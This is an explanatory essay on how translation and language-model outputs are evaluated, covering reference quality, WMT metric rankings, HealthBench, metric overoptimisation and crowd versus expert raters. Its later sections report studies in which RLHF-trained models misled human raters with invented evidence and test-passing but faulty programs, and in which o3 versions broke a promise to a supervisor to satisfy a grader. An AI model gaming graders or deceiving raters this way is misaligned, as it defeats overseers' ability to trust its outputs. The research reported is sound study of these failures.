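|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 English–German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
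| 2024 English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

The share of reference segments with errors, shown in the last column, is a poor guide to the reference's rank. Raters found an error in 86% of the English–Chinese reference segments in 2022 and still placed the reference first, because the machines did worse. The Spanish reference had the fewest faulty segments, but seven systems ranked above it. The main change in 2024 was that the competing systems were better.

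These ranks also depend on the raters. A professional translator may choose an unexpected wording for a good reason that a rater doesn't see, and a fluent machine translation may contain a mistake that the rater misses. Either would lower the human reference's rank. The raters found fewer or less serious errors in the best machine translations, but we would need further evidence to conclude that those translations were better.

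Kim and colleagues also deliberately damaged references to test metrics. They swapped names for others of the same type, such as Pablo Picasso for the painter Vicente Siso, so that an output with the correct name no longer matched the reference. None of the metrics they tested handled this reliably, and in a ranking of nine translation systems, the swaps reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs. Real references contain such mistakes too. In the three language pairs where WMT's raters had a separate category for wrong names, these made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors they marked.

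In WMT's 2020 metrics results, however, correlations with human ratings hardly changed between references of different quality. The first table suggests that both findings can be true because a reference that penalises every system about equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Whether references still help

WMT's 2025 results were a reason to hesitate before dropping references, even if they are often worse than the output. Lavie and colleagues tested some evaluators with and without the reference, including TASER, which prompts OpenAI's o3 model to assess a translation, and MetricX-25, a learned metric. The scores below are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. Scores for whole systems are soft pairwise accuracies, and scores for single passages measure how often the evaluator ordered two translations as the raters did, counting ties.

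| Evaluator | Systems, with reference | Systems, without | Passages, with reference | Passages, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.849 | – | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | – | 0.554 | – |

Both evaluators did better with a reference. GPT-4.1 scored highest for whole systems without one, but on single passages it did worse than chrF, which only counts matching characters. The organisers found this surprising and couldn't fully explain it. They noted that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and that the languages and the quality of the translations varied more.

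The average hides large differences between language pairs. In five pairs, including English into Estonian and Icelandic, the human reference was alone in the top group. In three others (English into Russian and Chinese, and Czech into German), it ranked around the middle. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and three similar metrics were 0.14 to 0.16 lower in those three pairs than in the first five, while COMET-22's score was only 0.04 lower.

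References may not explain all of this. Systems for widely used languages are often closer in quality, which makes any metric look worse. But several language models that judged without a reference scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher in the second group, so the comparison can't have been harder for every metric. These models are probably also better at Russian and Chinese than at Icelandic, which is another difference between the two groups. Poor references are the most likely reason the matching metrics fell so far behind, though these data don't show how much of the gap they caused.

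The following year, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. WMT told developers of automatic evaluators that any references they received would be edited machine translations or pseudo-references, which are machine translations selected by a program. An editor corrects the errors they notice and leaves the rest, so an edited reference keeps much of the original system's wording and perhaps some of its mistakes.

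The overview paper on the 2026 evaluators is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from it that show language models ahead at both levels. On single passages, evaluators were judged by how well differences in their scores correlated with differences in human scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, both without a reference, while COMET-22 reached 0.610 and chrF 0.601 with one. A year earlier, metrics with references had led on single passages. The change could be due to better models, worse references, the new rating protocol or the new statistic, since WMT changed all of them at once.

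### References that machines write

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made the pseudo-references for WMT's 2026 evaluation. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. Three reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and a program picked one for each document.

Some of the translations the program chose as pseudo-references were much worse than those from the best systems in the evaluation. Human raters later scored the translations from 0 to 100. Pseudo-references from a leading general-purpose model scored within 2 points of the strongest systems, while those from an open translation model scored 14 to 17 points lower than the strongest systems.

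Even so, the pseudo-references ranked systems about as well as human references did. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to score 30 systems on 1,363 segments that had both a pseudo-reference and a human translation written from scratch. The chrF ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.83 with the human ranking when they used the pseudo-references and 0.82 when they used the human translations. This comparison covers only one metric and six language pairs, but it suggests that a reference doesn't have to be better than the systems' output to put most of the systems in the right order.

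GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the pseudo-references but came eighth in the human evaluation. It had written 23% of the pseudo-references, so it shared its habits of wording with the text it was scored against, just as the statistical systems of 2006 shared theirs with the parliamentary translators. Replacing human references with machine ones can therefore shift the bias toward a different system instead of removing it.

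Working without any reference causes other errors. Before Kanojia and colleagues added a language check, the reference-free metrics led their program to choose about 145 documents in the wrong language. For 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, it chose Russian. In one case, a short piece of film dialogue, all three metrics gave a Russian version the best score, ahead of a correct Kazakh one. Comparing the words with even a mediocre Kazakh reference would have exposed the mistake.

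### Raters who work from a reference

People can also judge an output by its closeness to a reference, as many of WMT's raters did for translations into English. Researchers disagree about whether this biased them. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) reported an experiment in which different groups scored the same translations with different references. People who had the same reference agreed with each other more than people who had different ones, and the paper concluded that the reference strongly influenced the scores. *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) argued that earlier analyses contained errors, and found no significant evidence of bias in a new experiment with crowd workers.

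Human raters can accept a harmless rewording that BLEU would penalise, so translationese in the reference should affect them less than it affects metrics. But this flexibility doesn't help raters who can't read the source when the reference gets a fact wrong, such as naming Pablo Picasso instead of Vicente Siso.

WMT's current raters judge translations against the source text, which avoids the problem and lets them judge the human reference like any other translation. Only people who could work out for themselves what a good answer looks like can do this. Someone who uses an answer key to grade a chatbot's solution to an unfamiliar physics problem is like a rater who can't read the source.

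### News summaries that beat their references

Researchers in automatic summarization had the same problem when large language models arrived. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, given only a short instruction, with models trained on thousands of reference summaries. GPT-3 had clearly lower ROUGE scores than the best trained models on the standard test sets. But when people picked the best and worst summaries of recent CNN and BBC articles, they chose GPT-3's as the best far more often than any other model's.

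The trained models had an advantage similar to that of the statistical translation systems. They had learned the length, style and conventions of the reference summaries, which raised their ROUGE scores. But the references were only part of the problem, because metrics that didn't use a reference also failed to evaluate GPT-3's summaries reliably. Researchers had developed and tested those metrics on older systems with different weaknesses.

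Many of the references were poor because nobody had written them as summaries. XSum, one of the standard collections, consists of BBC articles whose opening sentence serves as a summary of the rest. Journalists often put a name or a figure in the first sentence and don't repeat it, so the "summary" contains facts that the remaining text doesn't support. A model can match those facts only if it has learned to invent plausible details, and even then only sometimes.

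Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested how much this mattered in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They hired freelance writers to summarise some of the articles properly, then checked how ROUGE-L scores against the old and new references correlated with human ratings of faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports the summary. Across systems, the correlation was negative with the original XSum references, so ROUGE-L tended to give less faithful models higher scores. With the freelancers' summaries it was clearly positive. The systems, human ratings and metric were the same in both cases, so this is unusually direct evidence that bad references can reverse a metric's correlation with human ratings.

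Raters had preferred the best language models' summaries to the original references, which looked like superhuman performance, but the best model was only about equal to the freelancers who wrote the new summaries. The freelancers paraphrased more, the model copied more from the article, and individual raters differed in which style they liked. When a reference ranks below a machine's output, the reason may therefore only be that the reference was produced cheaply. The same could be true of some WMT translations, since a translator with more time might have beaten the systems that outranked the 2024 references.

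### Physicians who improve on AI answers

It is harder to blame carelessness when reference texts come from experts who were asked for their best work. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked physicians for this in *HealthBench*, a test of how well language models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it.

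*HealthBench* has no reference answers in the usual sense. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria an answer meets:

score = (points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points available)

Suppose the criteria for a question about chest pain are advising an emergency call (+10), asking about other symptoms (+6), using plain language (+4) and recommending an unsuitable drug (−8). A plain two-sentence reply that only tells the person to call an ambulance gets 14 out of 20, or 70%. A longer reply that meets all the positive criteria but also recommends the drug gets 12 out of 20, or 60%. Without the drug it would get 100%. Harmless rewordings no longer affect the score, but a short answer usually misses points for what it leaves out.

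OpenAI then asked physicians to write the best answers they could, under three conditions. Some could search the web but not use AI. Others saw answers from OpenAI models of around September 2024 and could edit or ignore them. The rest saw answers from models released around April 2025.

The physicians who worked without AI scored well below the models. Those who saw the older models' answers still wrote better ones on average, but those who saw answers from models about seven months newer did not.

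This puts physicians in the same position as WMT's translators. Scoring models by their distance from an expert's answer would penalise the newer models for being better than the expert, at least by *HealthBench*'s criteria. That makes a physician's written answer a doubtful standard for this task. It doesn't mean that the models are better doctors, because the criteria reward thoroughness and physicians don't normally write long replies to typed questions.

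But writing an answer and judging one are different skills. A physician writing a complete answer has to think of every relevant point in the time available, while one judging it only has to recognise whether its points are right and whether anything important is missing. The *HealthBench* physicians were good enough at something close to judging to write the criteria that their colleagues' answers fell short of. WMT's raters likewise found errors in professional translations, although few could have been sure of producing better ones themselves.

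Editing requires both skills, which makes the result with the newer models hard to interpret. The physicians may have found nothing worth changing. They may have missed real errors, or corrected some and introduced others. They may have made improvements that earned no points under the criteria. Comparing only the average scores before and after editing can't distinguish these possibilities, and only missed errors would count against physicians as judges.

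*HealthBench* also doesn't show that physicians' judgment is sound. Its criteria contain only what physicians thought of. If most physicians don't know about a dangerous interaction between two drugs, their answers will omit it, and the criteria probably will too. A model would then get no credit for warning about the interaction and lose no points for recommending the combination.

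## What happens when systems are optimised for a score or for approval

A metric's errors do more damage once developers use the metric to build the system, because some outputs then reach the evaluation only because the metric overrated them. Researchers call it overoptimisation when selection or training raises a score without a matching rise in quality. Translation developers have seen this with learned metrics, and chatbot developers, who train their systems on human approval, could see it with human raters.

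### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a system produces 100 translations of one sentence and a program keeps the one with the highest metric score. As in the earlier error model, each score is the translation's true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is 3.55 points above average. The part of this gain that is real equals quality's share of the variance:

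real share = Vq / (Vq + Vm)

Here that fraction is one half, so the winner's quality is 1.77 points above average. Now suppose the system improves and the spread of quality among its translations halves.

| Spread of quality | Spread of error | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 20% |

The gain in score shrinks by about a fifth and the gain in quality by about two thirds. When the candidates are uniformly good, selecting by score mostly picks those the score overrates.

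Selection also makes comparisons with other systems unfair. If a rival produces one translation per sentence and its true quality is 2.5 points above the first system's average without selection, it also scores 2.5 points above that average, because its translations weren't selected by score. With selection, the first system scores 3.55 points above the same average, but its true quality is only 1.77 points above it. The metric therefore ranks the worse system first, which is a loss of validity.

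In this model quality still rises a little with every extra candidate, but if some bad outputs get very high scores, adding too many candidates can lower it. Suppose one output in 100 is fluent nonsense, 3 points below the ordinary average in quality, and the metric scores it above everything else. With 10 candidates, the chance of at least one such output is 10%, and the top-scoring candidate is on average 0.70 points better than an ordinary output. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63%, and the top-scoring candidate is on average 1.25 points worse.

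### Choosing translations with a metric

Developers use two versions of this procedure. In reranking, a reference-free metric scores each candidate and the program keeps the one with the best score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. No human translation is available during decoding, so the program treats the system's other candidates as references and keeps the candidate with the best average score against them. This assumes that a translation resembling many of the system's other attempts is more likely to be right.

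Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidates per passage and tried both methods with many metrics. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which produces a single translation by taking the most likely next word at every step. MBR decoding with MetricX cut the average MetricX penalty from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, a metric from another family, from 82.3 to 85.5, but lowered the score on the character-matching metric chrF from 57.2 to 50.3.

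Raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese–English, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although other learned metrics had scored them significantly better.

In one of the Chinese passages, a seller says that an online order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. In the candidate translation that scored best under both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, the seller doesn't have the item in stock. This translation reads well, but raters gave it 11 penalty points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation. Two other metrics, COMET-22 and a version of COMETKiwi, scored it below the greedy translation.

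In earlier studies, people did prefer translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains used to come from fluency and style, and that modern models write so fluently without selection that little is left to gain. In their data, selection generally reduced fluency errors for widely used languages and made accuracy worse for most language pairs. This matches the prediction in the second row of the table, but their explanation remains a hypothesis because they tested one model and didn't repeat the experiment with an older one.

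Choosing by several metrics worked better. When the program ranked the candidates under each metric and kept the one with the best average rank, raters found significantly fewer errors than with greedy decoding. This helps more when the metrics make different mistakes. Under the conditions in the second row of the table, averaging four metrics with unrelated errors would raise the gain in quality from 0.56 to 0.89. If the errors of any two metrics had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would be only 0.61.

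### Why a different metric doesn't solve the problem

A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that this is often not enough. They call it metric interference when developers tune and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones. Most learned metrics are built on similar networks and trained on similar human ratings, so they share errors as well as strengths.

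The team first tested the use of metrics to filter training data. They trained four copies of a small language model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, choosing the examples at random for one copy and by the scores of a different metric for each of the others. On English–Chinese, each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had filtered. Most metrics scored filtered data above random data, so the filtering probably helped, but which filter ranked best depended on the metric used to score the models.

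The distortion was stronger when the metric was used to choose the final translations. With MBR decoding on 20 candidates, COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the selected translation was better or worse than the greedy one for about 63% of English–Chinese passages. In about a third, COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. Even translations whose chrF score hadn't changed gained almost 2 COMET points on average. When one ordinary system leads another by that much, people prefer it about 95% of the time. Selecting with BLEURT, another learned metric, also inflated COMET's scores, though less.

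Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation. One entry, Tower-v2, had used COMET for MBR decoding. It came first in every language pair on the automatic scores, but not with human raters.

They propose a correction called MintAdjust, which replaces the optimised system's COMET score with a prediction based on other metrics' scores. The program that makes the prediction is trained on translations that weren't selected using any metric. MintAdjust raised soft pairwise accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685 on pairs of Tower-v2 and a leading language model, but left it at 0.828 over all pairs involving Tower-v2. MetricX, which hadn't been used to select any of the translations, scored 0.822 over all pairs, so switching to it would not have improved accuracy.

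### The 2025 ranking before and after human evaluation

In 2025, WMT published an automatic ranking before its human results were ready. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the order might favour systems that had used metrics for reranking or MBR decoding. To limit this bias, they averaged scores from three learned metrics and two language models prompted to act as judges. They noted that some bias could remain, because the learned metrics' scores correlate closely and some teams had trained their systems on the same judging prompt, GEMBA.

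Many systems moved far up or down the ranking when human scores were added. The table shows some of the larger shifts, counting only the 18 machine systems that raters scored in each language pair.

| Language pair | System | Place on automatic scores | Place with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 7th |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2nd | 12th |
| English–Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10th | 3rd |
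| English–Icelandic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 4th |
| English–Russian | CommandA-WMT | 2nd | 8th |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | 12th | 3rd |
| English–Italian | Laniqo | 10th | 18th |

Systems ranked next to each other often differ by less than chance would produce, so only large changes in rank mean much. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it using the metric XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA as reward signals. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain its fall, and note that at least some of the other systems that dropped had also used metrics in training or reranking.

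The separate scores for English–Czech fit that explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.639 to 0.574 on XCOMET-XL, a smaller relative of the metric it was trained on, and also led on the other two learned metrics. Both language-model judges put Gemini slightly ahead, and so did the raters, by 88.7 to 87.1. The disagreement was larger for Laniqo, which ranked second of 42 systems on XCOMET-XL but 30th with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Raters placed it 17th of the 19 machine systems they scored. Selection with a COMET-style metric would produce this pattern, though the rankings alone can't establish the cause.

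Optimisation doesn't explain every drop. In English–Egyptian Arabic, raters gave each of the four systems with the best automatic scores less than 4 points out of 100. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a kind of error that reference-free metrics usually miss.

Training on metrics may also have brought real improvements. Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters, yet raters put it among the five best machine systems in 13 of 16 language pairs. Without a version of the system trained some other way, we can't say how much of its quality came from training on metrics.

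WMT also used the automatic ranking in 2025 to decide which systems people would rate. For 2026, it planned to have people evaluate every submission except obviously bad outliers.

### Training on human preferences

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who collected hard examples for their Last Translation Benchmark, note that human evaluation avoids the risk that developers will optimise systems for a particular metric. Human evaluation offers less protection when developers optimise systems for human approval, as most chatbot developers do.

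The usual way to optimise a chatbot for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use many votes between pairs of answers, like those on Chatbot Arena, to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Like a learned translation metric, a reward model picks up its raters' mistakes and adds its own.

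Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured how far developers can push such a model before quality suffers. Human raters would have had to cast a very large number of votes, so a fixed "gold" reward model took their place. It supplied the labels for training other reward models, called proxies, and the team then optimised language models against the proxies. They did this both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of several outputs. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score:

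R = d × (α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's outputs differ from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, among other things. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), found by setting the derivative to zero. It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the original model.

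*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect, so their results don't give a rule for how many more human judgements it would take to delay the decline.

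Both experiments used the gold model or GPT-4, rather than people, as the final judge and treated its judgments as correct. They therefore show what happens when a program imitates a judge imperfectly, but not what happens when the judge is also wrong.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. The team compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

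For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team wrote a simple rule. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, since raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, while those verdicts correlated with correctness at only 0.49.

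The team hired 35 people with experience of reading tasks, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to rate the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to rate the programs. Raters had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and didn't know which version of the model had produced the output. The false-positive rates below are the shares of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

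| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

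A change like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then has an approval rate of 62.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time has a rate of 66%. If training raises the acceptance of the first model's wrong answers to 70%, its approval rate rises to 75%, above the second model's, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

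Training made the models' wrong answers harder to catch. Before training, a model sometimes started by defending one option and ended up arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became more convoluted and contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first. Some passed every test a rater wrote, including one that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

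Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The raters didn't put in less effort after the model was trained, since they still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on its programs. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. When the team trained models with actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. That control is the best evidence that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

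The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. The programming reward imitated a weak way of checking code, which a developer with better tests wouldn't use. The experiment didn't vary the raters' skill or give them more time, so it doesn't show how expert a rater must be, or how long they need, before the effect disappears.

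### Models that follow the grader

The models in that experiment could have learned misleading habits by trial and error, without representing who was judging them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated program that scores its outputs in training. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

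They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

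| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that did what its developers wanted would have shown the opposite pattern. The team also tested neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. When the grader conflicted with users or leadership, the late version followed the grader more strongly than the early version did, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the model hadn't simply become more suggestible.

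These were intermediate versions, tested mainly on coding after researchers had implanted false beliefs in them, and the grader was a program. The results don't show that released chatbots treat human raters the same way. But they suggest that more training against a grader can make a model more responsive to what the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else.

### What carries over to human raters

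People are too slow for the kind of selection that caused trouble in translation, so nobody can search directly for the outputs that raters overrate most. MBR decoding with 128 candidates takes around 16,000 metric comparisons per passage. Kocmi and colleagues report that English–Estonian raters at WMT in 2025 spent about 90 seconds on each passage. At that rate, one person would need more than three hours to score 128 candidates for a single passage.

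A reward model removes that limit, because it can score millions of answers after learning from a fixed set of human judgements. Its score combines true quality, errors that the raters share, and errors of its own. If these have variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, picking the best of 100 answers raises the score by 2.51 points, of which 0.63 is quality, 0.63 is the raters' shared error and 1.25 is the reward model's own error. New raters who share the original raters' errors would not count the reward model's own error as quality, but they would still see an improvement of 1.25 points, twice the real one.

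The first kind of failure, in which a system exploits scoring errors that only a metric makes, is therefore mostly a problem for metrics. Pombal and colleagues mention earlier work in which systems optimised for BLEURT produced absurd translations that scored highly but that any competent rater would reject. In 2025, WMT's raters could correct the automatic ranking because they saw faults that the metrics had missed. Systems can still exploit human raters through errors that look right to them, such as a fabricated statistic or a faulty program that passes the obvious tests.

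A more varied group of raters should help for the same reason combining metrics did, provided the raters miss different things. Ten raters who all lack the time to check a quotation would probably miss the same errors, as would ten metrics trained on the same data.

People can also change their standards without being retrained. Raters who learn that a model invents quotations can start checking them, whereas a fixed metric will keep overrating output with the same kind of error. But raters first have to find out that they were wrong, and if a program passes a rater's own tests, the rater gets no sign that it fails most others.

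A new standard can then change how the model behaves, for better or worse. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A grader that can recognise honesty could therefore help make the model more honest. But if raters ask for accurate sources and can't check them, training will still reward any source that looks accurate.

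## How crowd ratings of translations failed and experts replaced them

In 2018 and 2019, human raters scored some machine translations as high as professional ones or higher. When professional translators judged the same or similar texts, they usually preferred the human translations. The disagreement between the two groups was a problem for researchers, who had for years assumed that a metric is wrong when it disagrees with people.

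### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, announced that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined human parity on a test set as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the system's output and their scores for human translations of the same texts. Under this definition, parity is easier to reach when raters can't tell good translations apart.

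The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to score translations of single sentences against the Chinese source by direct assessment. The team planted damaged translations to catch careless workers. They ran the evaluation three times on one set of sentences and once on each of three others. In the combined results for the first set, the best system averaged 69.0 points out of 100 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. The workers gave Google Translate only 54.1, so they weren't guessing. But they worked fast. In each round, 15 workers spent about two hours each to produce 4,200 scores in total, which is at most 26 seconds per score.

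### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators to choose between the same human and Microsoft translations. Half saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, while the other half saw only the English and judged fluency. All of them rated both single sentences in random order and complete news articles.

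| Question | Text shown | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even the professionals had no significant preference on adequacy when they rated single sentences, as in Microsoft's result, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they rated whole articles. One article was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated each sentence separately and called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article can see that they don't match.

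The samples were small. Each row is based on about 200 choices, and each single-sentence row comes from only two translators, because the team discarded ratings from people who had also seen the sentences in full articles.

### Source texts that were already translations

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences used to test Microsoft's system came from English news stories that WMT had translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences originally written in Chinese did use a more varied vocabulary. Half of the test was therefore unusually easy to translate.

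The team asked two professional translators and three native Chinese speakers who research language technology to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations side by side, following the order of each article. They converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for estimating players' strength from the results of games.

| Original language of the text | Raters | Human translation | Microsoft | Significant difference |
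|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese | Professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals saw a wider gap than the researchers did, and they agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers. Both groups were small, so individual habits could explain some of these differences.

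Toral's team also reanalyzed Microsoft's data. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers, too, had scored the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations. So the crowd had noticed at least some of the difference, but the overall average hid it because it included source texts that were themselves translations.

### The "superhuman" results of 2019

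WMT fixed part of the problem the following year by using only texts originally written in the source language and showing raters the sentences in their natural order. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that under these conditions, an English–Czech system that had beaten the human translation in 2018 scored significantly below it.

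But under the improved evaluation, WMT's raters scored Facebook's English–German system significantly above the human translation, and *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports that they also did so when scoring whole documents. Facebook AI (2019) announced that WMT's organisers had declared the translations "superhuman". Facebook's system also reached parity for English–Russian and German–English.

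WMT's raters were still crowd workers and machine translation researchers. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) repeated the comparisons on about 300 sentences per direction, with eight translators and six bilingual non-translators as raters. These raters saw the competing translations side by side, along with the neighbouring source sentences, and could open the full source article.

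| Direction | Raters | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 translators | 36.9% | 34.9% | No |
| English–German | 3 non-translators | 36.7% | 42.3% | No |
| English–Russian | 4 translators | 42.3% | 34.4% | Yes |
| English–Russian | 2 non-translators | 45.5% | 35.8% | Yes |
| German–English | 2 translators | 46% and 57% | 34% and 35% | Yes |
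| German–English | 1 non-translator | 19% | 66% | Yes |

The German–English rows show the clearest effect of expertise, but they depend on a single non-translator. The result also depended on which of WMT's two German–English human translations was compared with the machine's output. The translators significantly preferred one of them to the machine's output, but found no significant difference between the machine's output and the other, which WMT had used as the reference for its raters. For English–Russian, both groups preferred the human translation, so a lack of translation skill can't explain WMT's tie.

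For English–German, Toral rejected the claim of superhuman translation but not the claim of parity. Excluding ties, the translators favoured the human translation in 51.4% of 432 choices. That result is consistent with a true preference anywhere from about 47% to 56%.

Some of WMT's organisers defended their results in *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the 2018 claims were premature, but objected that the researchers who re-examined those claims had used outdated rating methods and non-standard significance tests, and hadn't worked out in advance how many ratings they needed. For the 2019 systems, they collected at least 15 ratings per translation from bilingual crowd workers who had passed quality checks, covering 540 segments in each language direction. Facebook's system again had slightly more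 top-scoring translations than the human translator for English–German and German–English.

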